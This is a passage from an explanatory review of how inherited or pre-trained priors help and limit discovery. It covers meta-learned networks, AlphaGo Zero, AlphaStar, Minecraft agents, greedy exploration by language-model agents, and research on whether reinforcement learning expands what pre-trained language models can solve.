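McCoy and Griffiths tested the prior-trained network on 56 artificial languages that it had not been trained on. An ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many examples as a specialised Bayesian program to reach the same accuracy, while the prior-trained network needed only slightly more than the program. The prior-trained network was also far quicker than the program, taking at most 2.5 minutes per language compared with up to seven days.

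The advantage was much smaller on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. McCoy and Griffiths measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, given a network's predictions. The prior-trained network averaged 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. With a small network and one thirty-second of the text, the figures were 51.2 and 57.4. A prior makes the most difference when data are scarce, as the Occam bound would suggest, but large networks with very little English gained almost nothing. Perhaps they first needed some English to adapt a prior that came from languages with no more than ten words.

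Pre-training also changes a network's biases, so the methods overlap, but they train for different goals. McCoy and Griffiths also tried pre-training on the artificial languages and found that it worked poorly for this purpose. Fernando and colleagues found something similar with a simpler task, fitting a new wave from ten points in five training steps. Networks with evolved starting weights adapted faster than one trained on many waves in the ordinary way. A network that has to give a single answer for all waves can do no better than their average, which may be a poor place to start learning any one of them.

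*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) disputes the word "prior". A Bayesian prior covers many hypotheses and keeps influencing the learner as data come in. MAML supplies only a single starting point, and later training doesn't penalize the network for moving away from it. This is a fair objection to the statistical claim, though the starting point is still a prior in the broader sense. The difference also matters in practice, because enough data can move the network far from a bad starting point. When developers train a language model with a KL penalty, the penalty limits this movement.

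Zebras and chicks seem to inherit some of each kind of structure. A zebra that runs within an hour of birth resembles the pre-trained network, at least in its behaviour. A rat that connects sickness with taste after a single meal resembles the prior-trained one, because it has to learn which food is bad. McCoy and Griffiths are careful not to claim that people acquired their biases through a process like MAML.

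### From simulated tasks to animals

The simulated cheetah, which learns one gait with a network of 6,092 weights, is far simpler than a foal. The largest compression that preserved good performance was about 3,500-fold, in a video game, whereas a complete list of the human brain's connections is about 600,000 times too long for the genome. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible genome network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so much greater compression is possible in principle. The resulting brain would work well only if simple rules can describe the wiring it needs, and experiments on small networks can't establish that for a large brain.

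Simulations can prove that a process would work under the stated conditions, which is useful when people have called it impossible, but they can't show that animals evolved that way. Santos and colleagues wrote in 2014 that there was no clear evidence for the Baldwin effect in nature, almost three decades after Hinton and Nowlan had demonstrated it on a computer. Selection experiments like those on fruit flies are better evidence about real animals, though they have covered tens of generations rather than thousands.

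The simulations also make exploration easier than it is for an animal. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms try every setting of their switches with equal probability and recognise the right combination as soon as they find it. A chick doesn't sample its possible actions evenly, and it may not notice that an action has helped. The networks that learned digits and photographs didn't have to explore at all.

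None of these simulations varied the strength of an inherited bias against an action that would have earned more reward. A programmer could do this without much difficulty by doubling the reward for gliding in Shuvaev and colleagues' cheetah, building newborns with different degrees of compression, and counting how many ever turned over onto their backs.

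## Game players and agents that start from human examples, or without them

To test fairly directly whether a prior keeps a program from finding good actions, developers can train one program on human games and another from random play, then have the two compete. In Go, the program that started from random play won. In StarCraft and Minecraft, programs without human examples hardly learned to play at all.

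### Go without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Lee, which learned partly from human experts' moves, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and learned only by playing against itself.

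AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. The network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The search uses these numbers to explore 1,600 continuations before each move. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search rated best and the actual result of the game, which makes the next search stronger.

For comparison, DeepMind trained an identical network to predict the moves in a database of amateur games. The human-trained player was better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. After three days, AlphaGo Zero still predicted professionals' moves less accurately than the human-trained player (49.0% compared with 54.3%), so it was stronger without playing more like a human. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it by 100 games to 0 after 72 hours.

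AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners, but came to prefer previously unknown variations. However, it was slow to learn ladders, a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn early.

The human-trained network only imitated human play, so these results don't show that human games would hold back a program that went on to learn for itself. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, because it used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. However, AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed features, so its human starting point may not explain the defeat.

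The search formula shows how a human prior could hide a move. At each step, the search picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total tries) / (1 + tries of this move)

where Q is the move's average estimated result so far, P is the probability the network gives it, and c is a constant. If P is tiny, the search may never try the move. DeepMind therefore mixed random noise into the probabilities for the current position, giving the noise a weight of one quarter. An empty board offers 362 options, including passing, so the noise adds an average of 0.25/362, or about 1 in 1,450, to each. That makes a one-in-a-million move nearly 700 times as likely on average, although the noise in any one search goes mostly to a few moves.

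### When random play earns almost nothing

AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, so it could work out where any sequence of moves would lead without playing it. It could also play millions of games against itself, and even a game between two random players has a winner to learn from. Chess and shogi (Japanese chess) share these features, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied the same approach to them. Many other tasks lack these features, which limits how far the Go result supports Sutton's case for learning from experience alone.

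StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only some of their opponent's actions. A player makes thousands of decisions in about ten minutes, with roughly 10²⁶ options at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, gives an example of why random exploration fails. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it starts building aircraft and uses them badly. To discover that aircraft can be useful, it would have to build and fly them well by chance, over thousands of steps.

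DeepMind's StarCraft agent, AlphaStar, avoided this problem by using human data in three ways. It first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty kept its choices close to those it had learned by imitation. It also earned extra reward for following strategies sampled from human games, such as the order of a player's first 20 buildings and units. In a 2019 experiment, DeepMind added these uses of human data one at a time.

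| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and sampled human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a player that never acts is rated 0, and the game's own "Very Easy" opponent is rated 418. The agent without human data was therefore worse than the "Very Easy" opponent. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation when the agent was free to drift away from human play, but 464 when a KL penalty discouraged it from drifting. The penalty probably kept the agent from abandoning strategies before it had learned to use them well, although a KL penalty can also prevent an agent from learning rewarded behavior that its prior makes unlikely.

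The experiment used one map, one pairing of the game's three races and a limited amount of training, so it doesn't prove that learning from scratch would always fail. The full AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players, while the version that only imitated them ranked above 84%.

AlphaStar's human prior may also have limited it a little. The agent could select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, but it didn't seem to use this ability, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to the prior. They couldn't easily test this by removing the prior, because the agent barely played without it.

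### Learning Minecraft from videos

In Minecraft, players gather materials and turn them into tools, which let them gather rarer materials. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained an agent to play with a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second. An agent facing a tree has to attack it 60 times in a row to get one log. If the agent chooses its actions at random, with a 50% chance of attacking each time, the chance of 60 attacks in a row is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

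The team collected about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos, but the videos didn't show which keys the players had pressed. The team therefore paid people to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They trained a network on about 2,000 hours of this play to infer each action from the images before and after it. They used this network to label the videos with actions, then trained the agent to imitate the labelled play.

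OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to teach the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. Skilled players often need more than 20. The agent got a reward for each item it obtained on the way. Without pre-training, it earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. With pre-training, it learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces, but it never smelted the ore into iron.

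Smelting appeared in the training videos, but Baker and colleagues suggest that the pre-trained agent gave it too low a probability to discover that it earned a reward. If so, this would be non-discovery under a soft bias, where an action with probability p takes an average of 1/p attempts to occur.

The agent got past this point after the researchers added a round of imitation on videos of the early game. The extra imitation didn't produce new behaviour by itself, but the agent took familiar steps more often, such as making 2.5 times as many crafting tables. With reinforcement learning after this extra round, the agent learned to make iron pickaxes in more than 80% of games, find diamonds in almost 20% and make a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal did these things in 57%, 15% and 12% of games, respectively. The result fits the low-probability explanation, though Baker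 and colleagues didn't report the probability of smelting before and after the extra imitation.

As in StarCraft, the agent needed a penalty for drifting from its starting policy. Without the penalty, it stopped improving after 100,000 games and never got beyond simple items such as planks and crafting tables. While it was learning to chop wood, it probably lost skills that it would need later but that had not yet earned any reward.

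### When people lose their usual cues

People playing a new game also rely on priors. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much these priors help by changing the look of a simple game without changing how it worked. Without being told, players had to collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. A different group of 120 people played each version.

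| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice creams for dangers and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues removed, along with those for platforms and ladders | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

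In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Misleading pictures slowed people down more than plain blocks did, as we would expect if people are slow to unlearn their expectations. The players kept dying and starting again, so they kept seeing evidence against those expectations.

The game was too hard for the learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller one to compare people with an agent that got extra reward for reaching surprising situations. People finished it in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when they couldn't recognise the objects. The agent needed about 4 million in both cases, roughly 600 times as many as people needed without recognisable objects. People still knew how gravity works and what arrow keys do, and they expected things that look alike to behave alike.

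Removing that last cue was the only visual change that slowed the agent, which then needed nearly twice as many actions. The agent also had a useful prior, because its convolutional network was designed to treat similar patterns alike. Its averages include only runs in which it finished the game, so they may overstate its speed.

A different game showed how a prior can keep people from finding a reward. The game had a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in what looked like empty space. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. The players' failure to find the hidden rewards is an example of non-discovery, although a player who only wanted to finish the game had little reason to search empty space.

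Players learned about keys and princesses from other games and everyday life, so these results provide little evidence about innate priors. However, Dubey and colleagues note that the most useful cue, the presence of distinct objects, depends on an ability that babies have by about two months, while the ability to recognise particular objects develops much later.

### Language models that settle too early

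A language model can explore without any change to its weights, by choosing each action based on a record in its prompt of its earlier actions and rewards. Two studies in 2024 found that language models did not explore reliably this way. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) investigated why, using three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model.

In one test, models pressed one of ten coloured buttons in each of 50 rounds, and each button had a different average reward. The smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 65%, and they rarely tried new buttons after about the tenth round. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried only 45%. Choosing at random for 50 rounds would, on average, try more than 99% of the buttons when there are ten and about 92% when there are 20.

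The models had a disposition to stick with whichever button had given the best rewards so far. They didn't start with a mistaken belief that one button was better, since the colours gave no clue about the rewards. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even then they chose the button with the best rewards so far 64% of the time.

The smallest model also tended to copy. When Schmied and colleagues gave it a history in which one action appeared repeatedly, it chose that action 96% of the time, even if the action earned a low reward. They attribute this to pre-training, which rewards a model for continuing a pattern. The largest model copied only 14% of the time but was still greedy, so copying can't fully explain why the models settled early on one action.

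*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports similar behaviour when an agent has to delegate work to one of two others. In 30 runs of 50 rounds each, most agents chose one partner within the first few rounds and used it almost exclusively after that. In many runs, the agent settled on the worse partner and never switched.

Further training doesn't reliably solve the problem. Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their models explore more. But in *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained on similar tasks earned more reward overall but were more likely than the pre-trained model to abandon the best option early. Both results could be right, since a model can try more options at first and still settle too soon. The second result also means greedy behaviour can come from reward training as well as pre-training.

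### Separating the prior from memory and prompting

A model that settles early on an answer might have a strong prior, or it might be failing to use a long record of what it has tried. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models three puzzles, each with a tempting but mediocre answer that was easy to find. In one, the model searched for the highest point of a hidden curve with several low hills and one tall, narrow peak. In another, it explored a tree in which some branches looked good at first but led nowhere. The third was a logic puzzle with hidden rules.

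GPT-5, with very little reasoning allowed, scored 0.72, 0.63 and 0.78 out of 1 on the three puzzles after 48 tries. Simple programs that explored widely before improving on their best answer scored 0.97, 0.96 and 0.84. In the logic puzzle, most of the score depended on setting four switches correctly. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of doing this, so 24 random guesses have about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. Models often changed only a few switches at a time and never found the right setting.

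JafariRaviz and colleagues then split the 48 tries into four separate runs of 12 and kept the best answer. On the tree puzzle, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.94. A perfect player would gain nothing from this, because it could make the same 48 tries in a single run. But half of the tree's main branches were good, so a model that picked one at random and stuck to it would have a 50% chance of picking a good branch in one run and a 94% chance of doing so at least once in four runs.

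They also replaced the full record with periodic summaries. With six summaries, a much smaller model's score on the curve puzzle rose from 0.33 to 0.62. The long record, rather than a weak tendency to explore, may therefore have caused part of the trouble. But the summaries also included notes on gaps in the search and a question about whether the model was stuck, so the improvement could have come from better memory or from better instructions.

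The two causes often occur together. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found limited exploration in 38 and memory problems in 27, so at least 18 runs had both.

Prompts can change a model's behaviour as much as training does. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) used prompts telling each model that it was a real human playing slot machines. One version let the model think out loud, and another told it not to explain its choice. In Schmied and colleagues' test with ten buttons, the larger models tried 65% of the buttons when they could write out their reasoning and only about 25% when they couldn't. Their pre-trained weights were the same in both cases, so a single score can't measure how strong a model's prior is.

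Telling a model exactly how to explore doesn't always make it explore either. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), a model carried out Thompson sampling step by step. It described its beliefs about five options in words and drew a plausible value for each. In many trials the draws favoured the option with the most successes so far, so the model still behaved greedily.

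Newer models still often stop exploring too early. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) had six of them control a simulated robot in kitchens where the information they needed was hidden, for example in a closed drawer or on the underside of a mug. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, completed 24% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra completed 23%. When the researchers supplied the missing information and had three models perform individual skills, such as opening a container, the models succeeded 72–81% of the time.

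Agents most often failed because they never looked for the evidence they needed (38–41% of cases). When an agent failed to open a hiding place, that drawer or cupboard had usually appeared in its camera images at least five times. This comes close to directly observing a failure to discover, but memory may also have contributed, because the agents kept only the two most recent sets of images alongside a full written record of each attempt.

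Liu and colleagues trained a smaller robot-control model on 5,000 demonstrations of good exploration, in which a scripted robot searched for what it needed. The model succeeded in only one of 500 attempts. It had no memory of earlier steps and often got stuck repeating the same movements.

Some current models learn well by trial and error, at least in simple cases. In one task, models had to open a box by sliding a chain of bolts in the right order. When a cover hid how the bolts blocked each other, GPT-6 Astra still succeeded 96% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 94% to 37%. In about half of its failed attempts, Opus pulled the same blocked bolt three or more times, failing to use the evidence it already had that the bolt wouldn't move.

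## Language models trained by reinforcement: does pre-training bound what they find?

Developers can also update a language model's weights based on its successes and failures. The model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and an algorithm makes the correct answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model to solve problems it could not solve after pre-training, or only makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve.

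### Rewards that a program can check

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It suits math problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests. The reward depends only on the final result, not on the reasoning, and GRPO or a similar algorithm uses it to adjust the weights.

The simplest score is pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, averaged over all problems. It hardly distinguishes a problem the model solves once in fifty attempts from one it never solves, so researchers also use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

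Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a test has only two problems.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0.01% |
| pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 51% |

With a single attempt, the trained model does four times as well as the untrained one. It stays ahead up to eight attempts, and the untrained model leads from nine attempts on. With 256 attempts, the untrained model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model usually solves only A.

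To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers draw n answers, where n is larger than k, and count the correct ones, c. The chance that a random selection of k of these answers contains no correct one is C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Subtracting this from 1 gives the estimate. If one of 256 answers is correct, the estimate of pass@128 is 0.5.

Sampling a large number of answers (k) to each question helps show whether a right answer is rare or practically absent, even though few people would want to read 256 answers. The difference matters for further training because a group of answers that are all wrong gives GRPO no learning signal.

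### The starting model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after this kind of training. For mathematics, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion. The problems ranged from school exercises to hard competition questions. They also tested programming and questions about images, where the starting models had already had some fine-tuning.

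The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the 7-billion-weight model solved 23 before training and 19 after, all 19 of them among the original 23. On a subset of about 50 programming problems, another model solved 23 before training and 20 after, only one of which it hadn't solved before.

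In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
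| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the new problems, the first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by about 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by about three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. Most of the narrowing therefore came late, when pass@1 was improving slowly.

Training also doesn't always narrow coverage. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three of the trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the starting model on the new problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier set. These gains were at most 1.2 points, so the experiments are better evidence that training adds little coverage than that it always reduces coverage.

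In mathematics, the program checks only the final answer, so lucky guesses may explain part of the starting models' success. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school problems, the starting model had solved 25 of the hardest problems, and for 24 of them it had given at least one properly reasoned answer.

Even this check may have been too lenient. In one of the two answers that Yue and colleagues reproduce as examples of correct reasoning, the starting model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then gets 805 for another sum that should be 905. The two mistakes cancel out, so the final answer is right. The programming results are more convincing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

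### How the pre-trained prior might explain it

Yue and colleagues attribute the pattern to the pre-trained prior. There are far more possible texts than possible moves in Go, so a language model, unlike AlphaGo Zero, needs pre-training to get its first rewards.

The same prior also determines which answers the model tries. An answer that departs far from it is usually nonsense and gets no reward, so training mostly reinforces answers that were already likely under the prior and discourages departures from it. The model therefore gets better at what it could already do and rarely finds anything else.

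This explanation accounts for the lack of new solutions more easily than for the loss of old ones. The losses may occur because all problems share the same weights. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92% of the time. Training then has no correct answer to reinforce, while updates from easier problems keep changing the weights and can make correct answers to the harder problem even rarer.

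Yue and colleagues also tested whether trained models solve fewer problems over many attempts because their answers are less varied. They raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the starting model's. It still solved fewer problems over many attempts, so lower randomness is only part of the cause. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. This is surprising, since the penalty keeps a model close to its prior and helped the StarCraft and Minecraft agents.

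None of these experiments varied the pre-training itself, so the explanation remains an interpretation. It does fit the result from a copy of one of the starting models, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its stronger model R1. The copy was given good answers, so it didn't have to find them first, and it outperformed the starting model at every number of attempts.

### Longer training

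Perhaps these models had too little reinforcement learning to get beyond their starting point. In 2025 Liu, Diao and colleagues presented ProRL, a method for much longer training, and argued that it lets a model solve some problems that the starting model can't solve even with extensive sampling. On this view, the starting model looks like an upper bound only in specialised subjects that its earlier training covered well. ProRL uses a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model, so the penalty doesn't permanently tie the model to its original prior.

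Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, then examined ProRL's models and several others in *The Invisible Leash*. They point out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so its support in the strict sense never changes. They therefore measure empirical support, the set of questions for which a model produces at least one correct answer in a fixed number of attempts. Comparing this set before and after training shows which questions the model kept, lost and gained.

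| Trained model | Kept | Lost | Gained | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 104 | 83 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. All six models attempted mathematics questions, and all but OLMo also attempted questions on science, programming, logic and factual knowledge. OLMo had 256 attempts per question, and the others had between 1,024 and 16,384.

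Some of this turnover is luck. If a model solves a question once in 1,024 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a run of 1,024. Two runs of the same model would therefore give different results on such a question almost half the time. But luck would produce about as many gains as losses. If ProRL's 223 changes were due to luck alone, about 112 of them would be losses, give or take 15, but 175 were. Phi-4's 23 losses and 16 gains are well within what luck could produce.

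Guessing may again bias the results. The answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 evenly spread random guesses would include the right one more than 99.9% of the time. ProRL's starting model solved 93% of the AIME24 problems with that many attempts, compared with 83% for an earlier version of the trained model. The starting model can't have been guessing evenly, since it missed two problems, but a model with more varied answers will guess right more often.

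ProRL's gains were real but uneven. Of the 48 questions the model became able to solve, 39 were outside mathematics, as the argument for ProRL would predict. But it also became unable to solve 113 others outside mathematics, so it had a net loss there too. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, training raised the success rate in a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both the base model and the trained model solved them all. In a game of counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the base model scored 40%.

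Wu and colleagues also measured the perplexity of ProRL and its starting model on reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model. Higher perplexity means that a model assigns the text a lower probability. On AIME24 problems that neither model had solved, perplexity rose from 8.76 before training to 14.91 after it. Training had apparently made the model less likely to generate this reasoning, which would make it harder to discover.

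The loss of coverage depends on the kind of training. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of a mathematics model on the same dataset, one with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates supplied answers. On Minerva, the starting model solved 63% of the problems within 256 attempts each. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 67%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 55%. With a single attempt, reinforcement learning did better, 41% to 36%.

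ProRL's starting model had already learned from R1's reasoning, so its prior came only partly from pre-training. ProRL's losses show that reinforcement learning can narrow what a model finds, but we can't tell from them how much of the limit comes from pre-training.

### A model whose pre-training is fully known

It is hard to tell whether a strategy that seems new in an ordinary language model was already in its training data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by inventing a small formal language and pre-training a network only on it.

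The language has 20 symbols, and each can expand into one or more short strings. If b expands into dff, for example, then dff can contract back into b. No two symbols share a string, so every contraction has only one correct result. For pre-training, Abdulsalam and colleagues generated long random chains in which each step was a single expansion or contraction.

In the reinforcement learning that followed, the network received a long string and had to contract it to a single symbol. It earned a reward if it wrote its steps in the right format and ended with the right symbol, even if the steps in between broke the rules.

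It also had a limit of 256 tokens per answer. The ordinary step-by-step solution fits within this limit on the easiest problems. At difficulty 2 it is one step too long, and it exceeds the limit by more as difficulty increases. A network has to use shortcuts to solve the harder problems.

Given up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the pre-trained network solved 10 of 16 problems at difficulty 1, 3 of 16 at difficulty 2, 1 of 16 at difficulty 3, and none at difficulties 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning on only difficulties 1 to 3, it could solve problems at difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

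Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules, so they could check every step. The network first became better at ordinary contractions. After about 5,000 rounds of training, it began to combine successive contractions into one. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, it would turn bae directly into a. By about round 12,500, these combined steps were more common than ordinary ones. Later it also learned to do two independent contractions at once, such as turning dffae into bc. It then reused these shortcuts on other problems.

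A simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, worked less well. It trains the network to imitate its own successful answers and discards the failures. The network trained this way improved faster at first but then levelled off. It tried many shortcuts too, but a large share of them broke the rules.

GRPO's use of failures could explain the difference. Suppose four answers in a group of 16 succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and six failures. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The answers with the shortcut have a total advantage of 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = −0.75, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the four successes, so it reinforces the shortcut in the one that contains it.

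Whether shortcuts emerged depended on the pre-training. When contractions rarely followed one another in the pre-training chains, the network never reliably developed shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues then made contractions more common overall without making them follow one another as often, but this didn't help. The pre-training apparently had to include such steps in succession before the network could learn to merge them.

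They also tested Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pre-trained language model, on simplifying logical circuits. They gave the logical operations meaningless names so the model couldn't just apply rules it already knew, and taught it to remove one operation at a time. Reinforcement learning then let it solve, with 16 attempts at each, 57 of 160 problems that were too long for this method. Before that, it had rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. It also used one shortcut that training had never required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

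These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures that the starting model practically never uses. But much of the difficulty comes from the token limit, and with more tokens the starting models might have solved many of the same problems by longer methods. Training therefore gave them a more efficient method, not necessarily answers they could never have reached.

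### Where the studies disagree

Much of the dispute comes from applying different standards, so both sides can be right about the same model. ProRL's supporters ask whether training makes any new problem solvable, and the 48 new questions count in ProRL's favour. Wu and colleagues ask whether a model gains more than it loses, and it doesn't.

The results also depend on which problems are tested. When a starting model already solves 96% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, few problems are left for training to add. Abdulsalam and colleagues chose problems that the starting model almost never solved, so its score could rise a lot but could hardly fall. Pass@k also counts solved problems regardless of method, so it can't show whether a model has found a better way to solve the same ones.

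Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning in trained models already exists in the starting model, which therefore sets an upper bound. This conclusion holds up fairly well for the mathematics models they tested, but the circuit results contradict it as a rule for all reinforcement training.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "exists", because a model may be able to produce a solution but almost never do so. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the whole solution about once in five billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it succeeds about 37% of the time. Training has only made familiar steps more reliable, but the model now often produces a solution that nobody would have seen it produce before.

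Rewards on easier problems can thus help a model reach its first success on a harder one sooner, as they did in the formal language. They may not help if none of the easier problems rewards the missing step.

### Changing what the model tries

If the starting distribution limits what a model finds, a developer can change that distribution. Xu, Chen and Chen (2026) did this in *How You Begin is How You Reason* without changing the model's weights. They put a learned prefix, a short sequence of adjustable numbers, in front of each question. One prefix began as an instruction to set up equations, and another as an instruction to split the problem into cases. Training rewarded correct answers and added a small bonus when a classifier could tell from an answer which prefix had produced it. The bonus kept the prefixes from becoming too similar.

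With four attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 52.0% of MATH500 without a prefix, 57.6% with prefixes trained without the bonus, and 69.2% with prefixes trained with it. Ordinary GRPO on all the weights also reached 69.2%, but the prefix method needed only between a third and a sixth of the computation across the models tested. With more than four attempts, the prefixes did better than ordinary GRPO and stayed ahead of the starting model. On the larger Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary GRPO did better at four attempts, 74.2% to 67.2%.

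Since the weights never changed, the prefixes can only have brought out abilities the model already had. On AMC, another set of competition problems, written instructions raised Qwen3-4B's score from 54% to 67% before any training. A starting model's pass@k score therefore depends on the prompt as well as on pre-training, so the starting model is a less definite upper bound than it appears. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, similarly found that a model's internal activity contains information about which of several strategies it is using. They suggest that developers could use this to direct exploration, but haven't yet tried it.

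Worked examples can provide the first successes instead. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) added two solved examples to half of the training problems at the start. They then steadily reduced this share to zero, so by the end the model had to solve every problem without examples.

Adding examples to GRPO training improved two small models' results on all five puzzle tasks. The gains ranged from 1.3 to 22.3 percentage points, and the largest was Qwen's rise from 53% to 76% at sorting words alphabetically. In Q, an unusual programming language, the share of problems solved rose from 5% to 26%, although the model trained with examples wrote valid code less often than the one trained without them (81% of the time compared with 89%). Training without examples seems to have taught the model to write code that ran but didn't solve the problem.

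Even a modest improvement before training can matter. Examples raised Qwen's initial success rate at sorting words from 1.3% to 8.7%. In a group of eight answers, this increases the chance of at least one success from about 10% to 52%, so about five times as many groups give the model something to learn from.

The benefit wasn't reliable, though. With another algorithm, RLOO, examples raised Qwen's score for sorting words from 20% to 67% but lowered its scores on matrix puzzles from 8.7% to 1.7% and on a pattern-finding task from 10.3% to 8.0%. Examples had also lowered the untrained model's score on the pattern-finding task, from 4.7% to 2.0%, so they may have misled it. But they had helped the untrained model with matrices, so this can't explain the drop on matrix puzzles.

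A third approach begins by teaching the model what to avoid. In *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a model answer questions, then hid the question while updating the weights. They call this reinforcement learning in "pre-train space" because the model learns from the answer's text alone, as it does in pre-training. For the first 10 to 25 steps, they used only wrong answers and made them less likely, then switched to ordinary GRPO.

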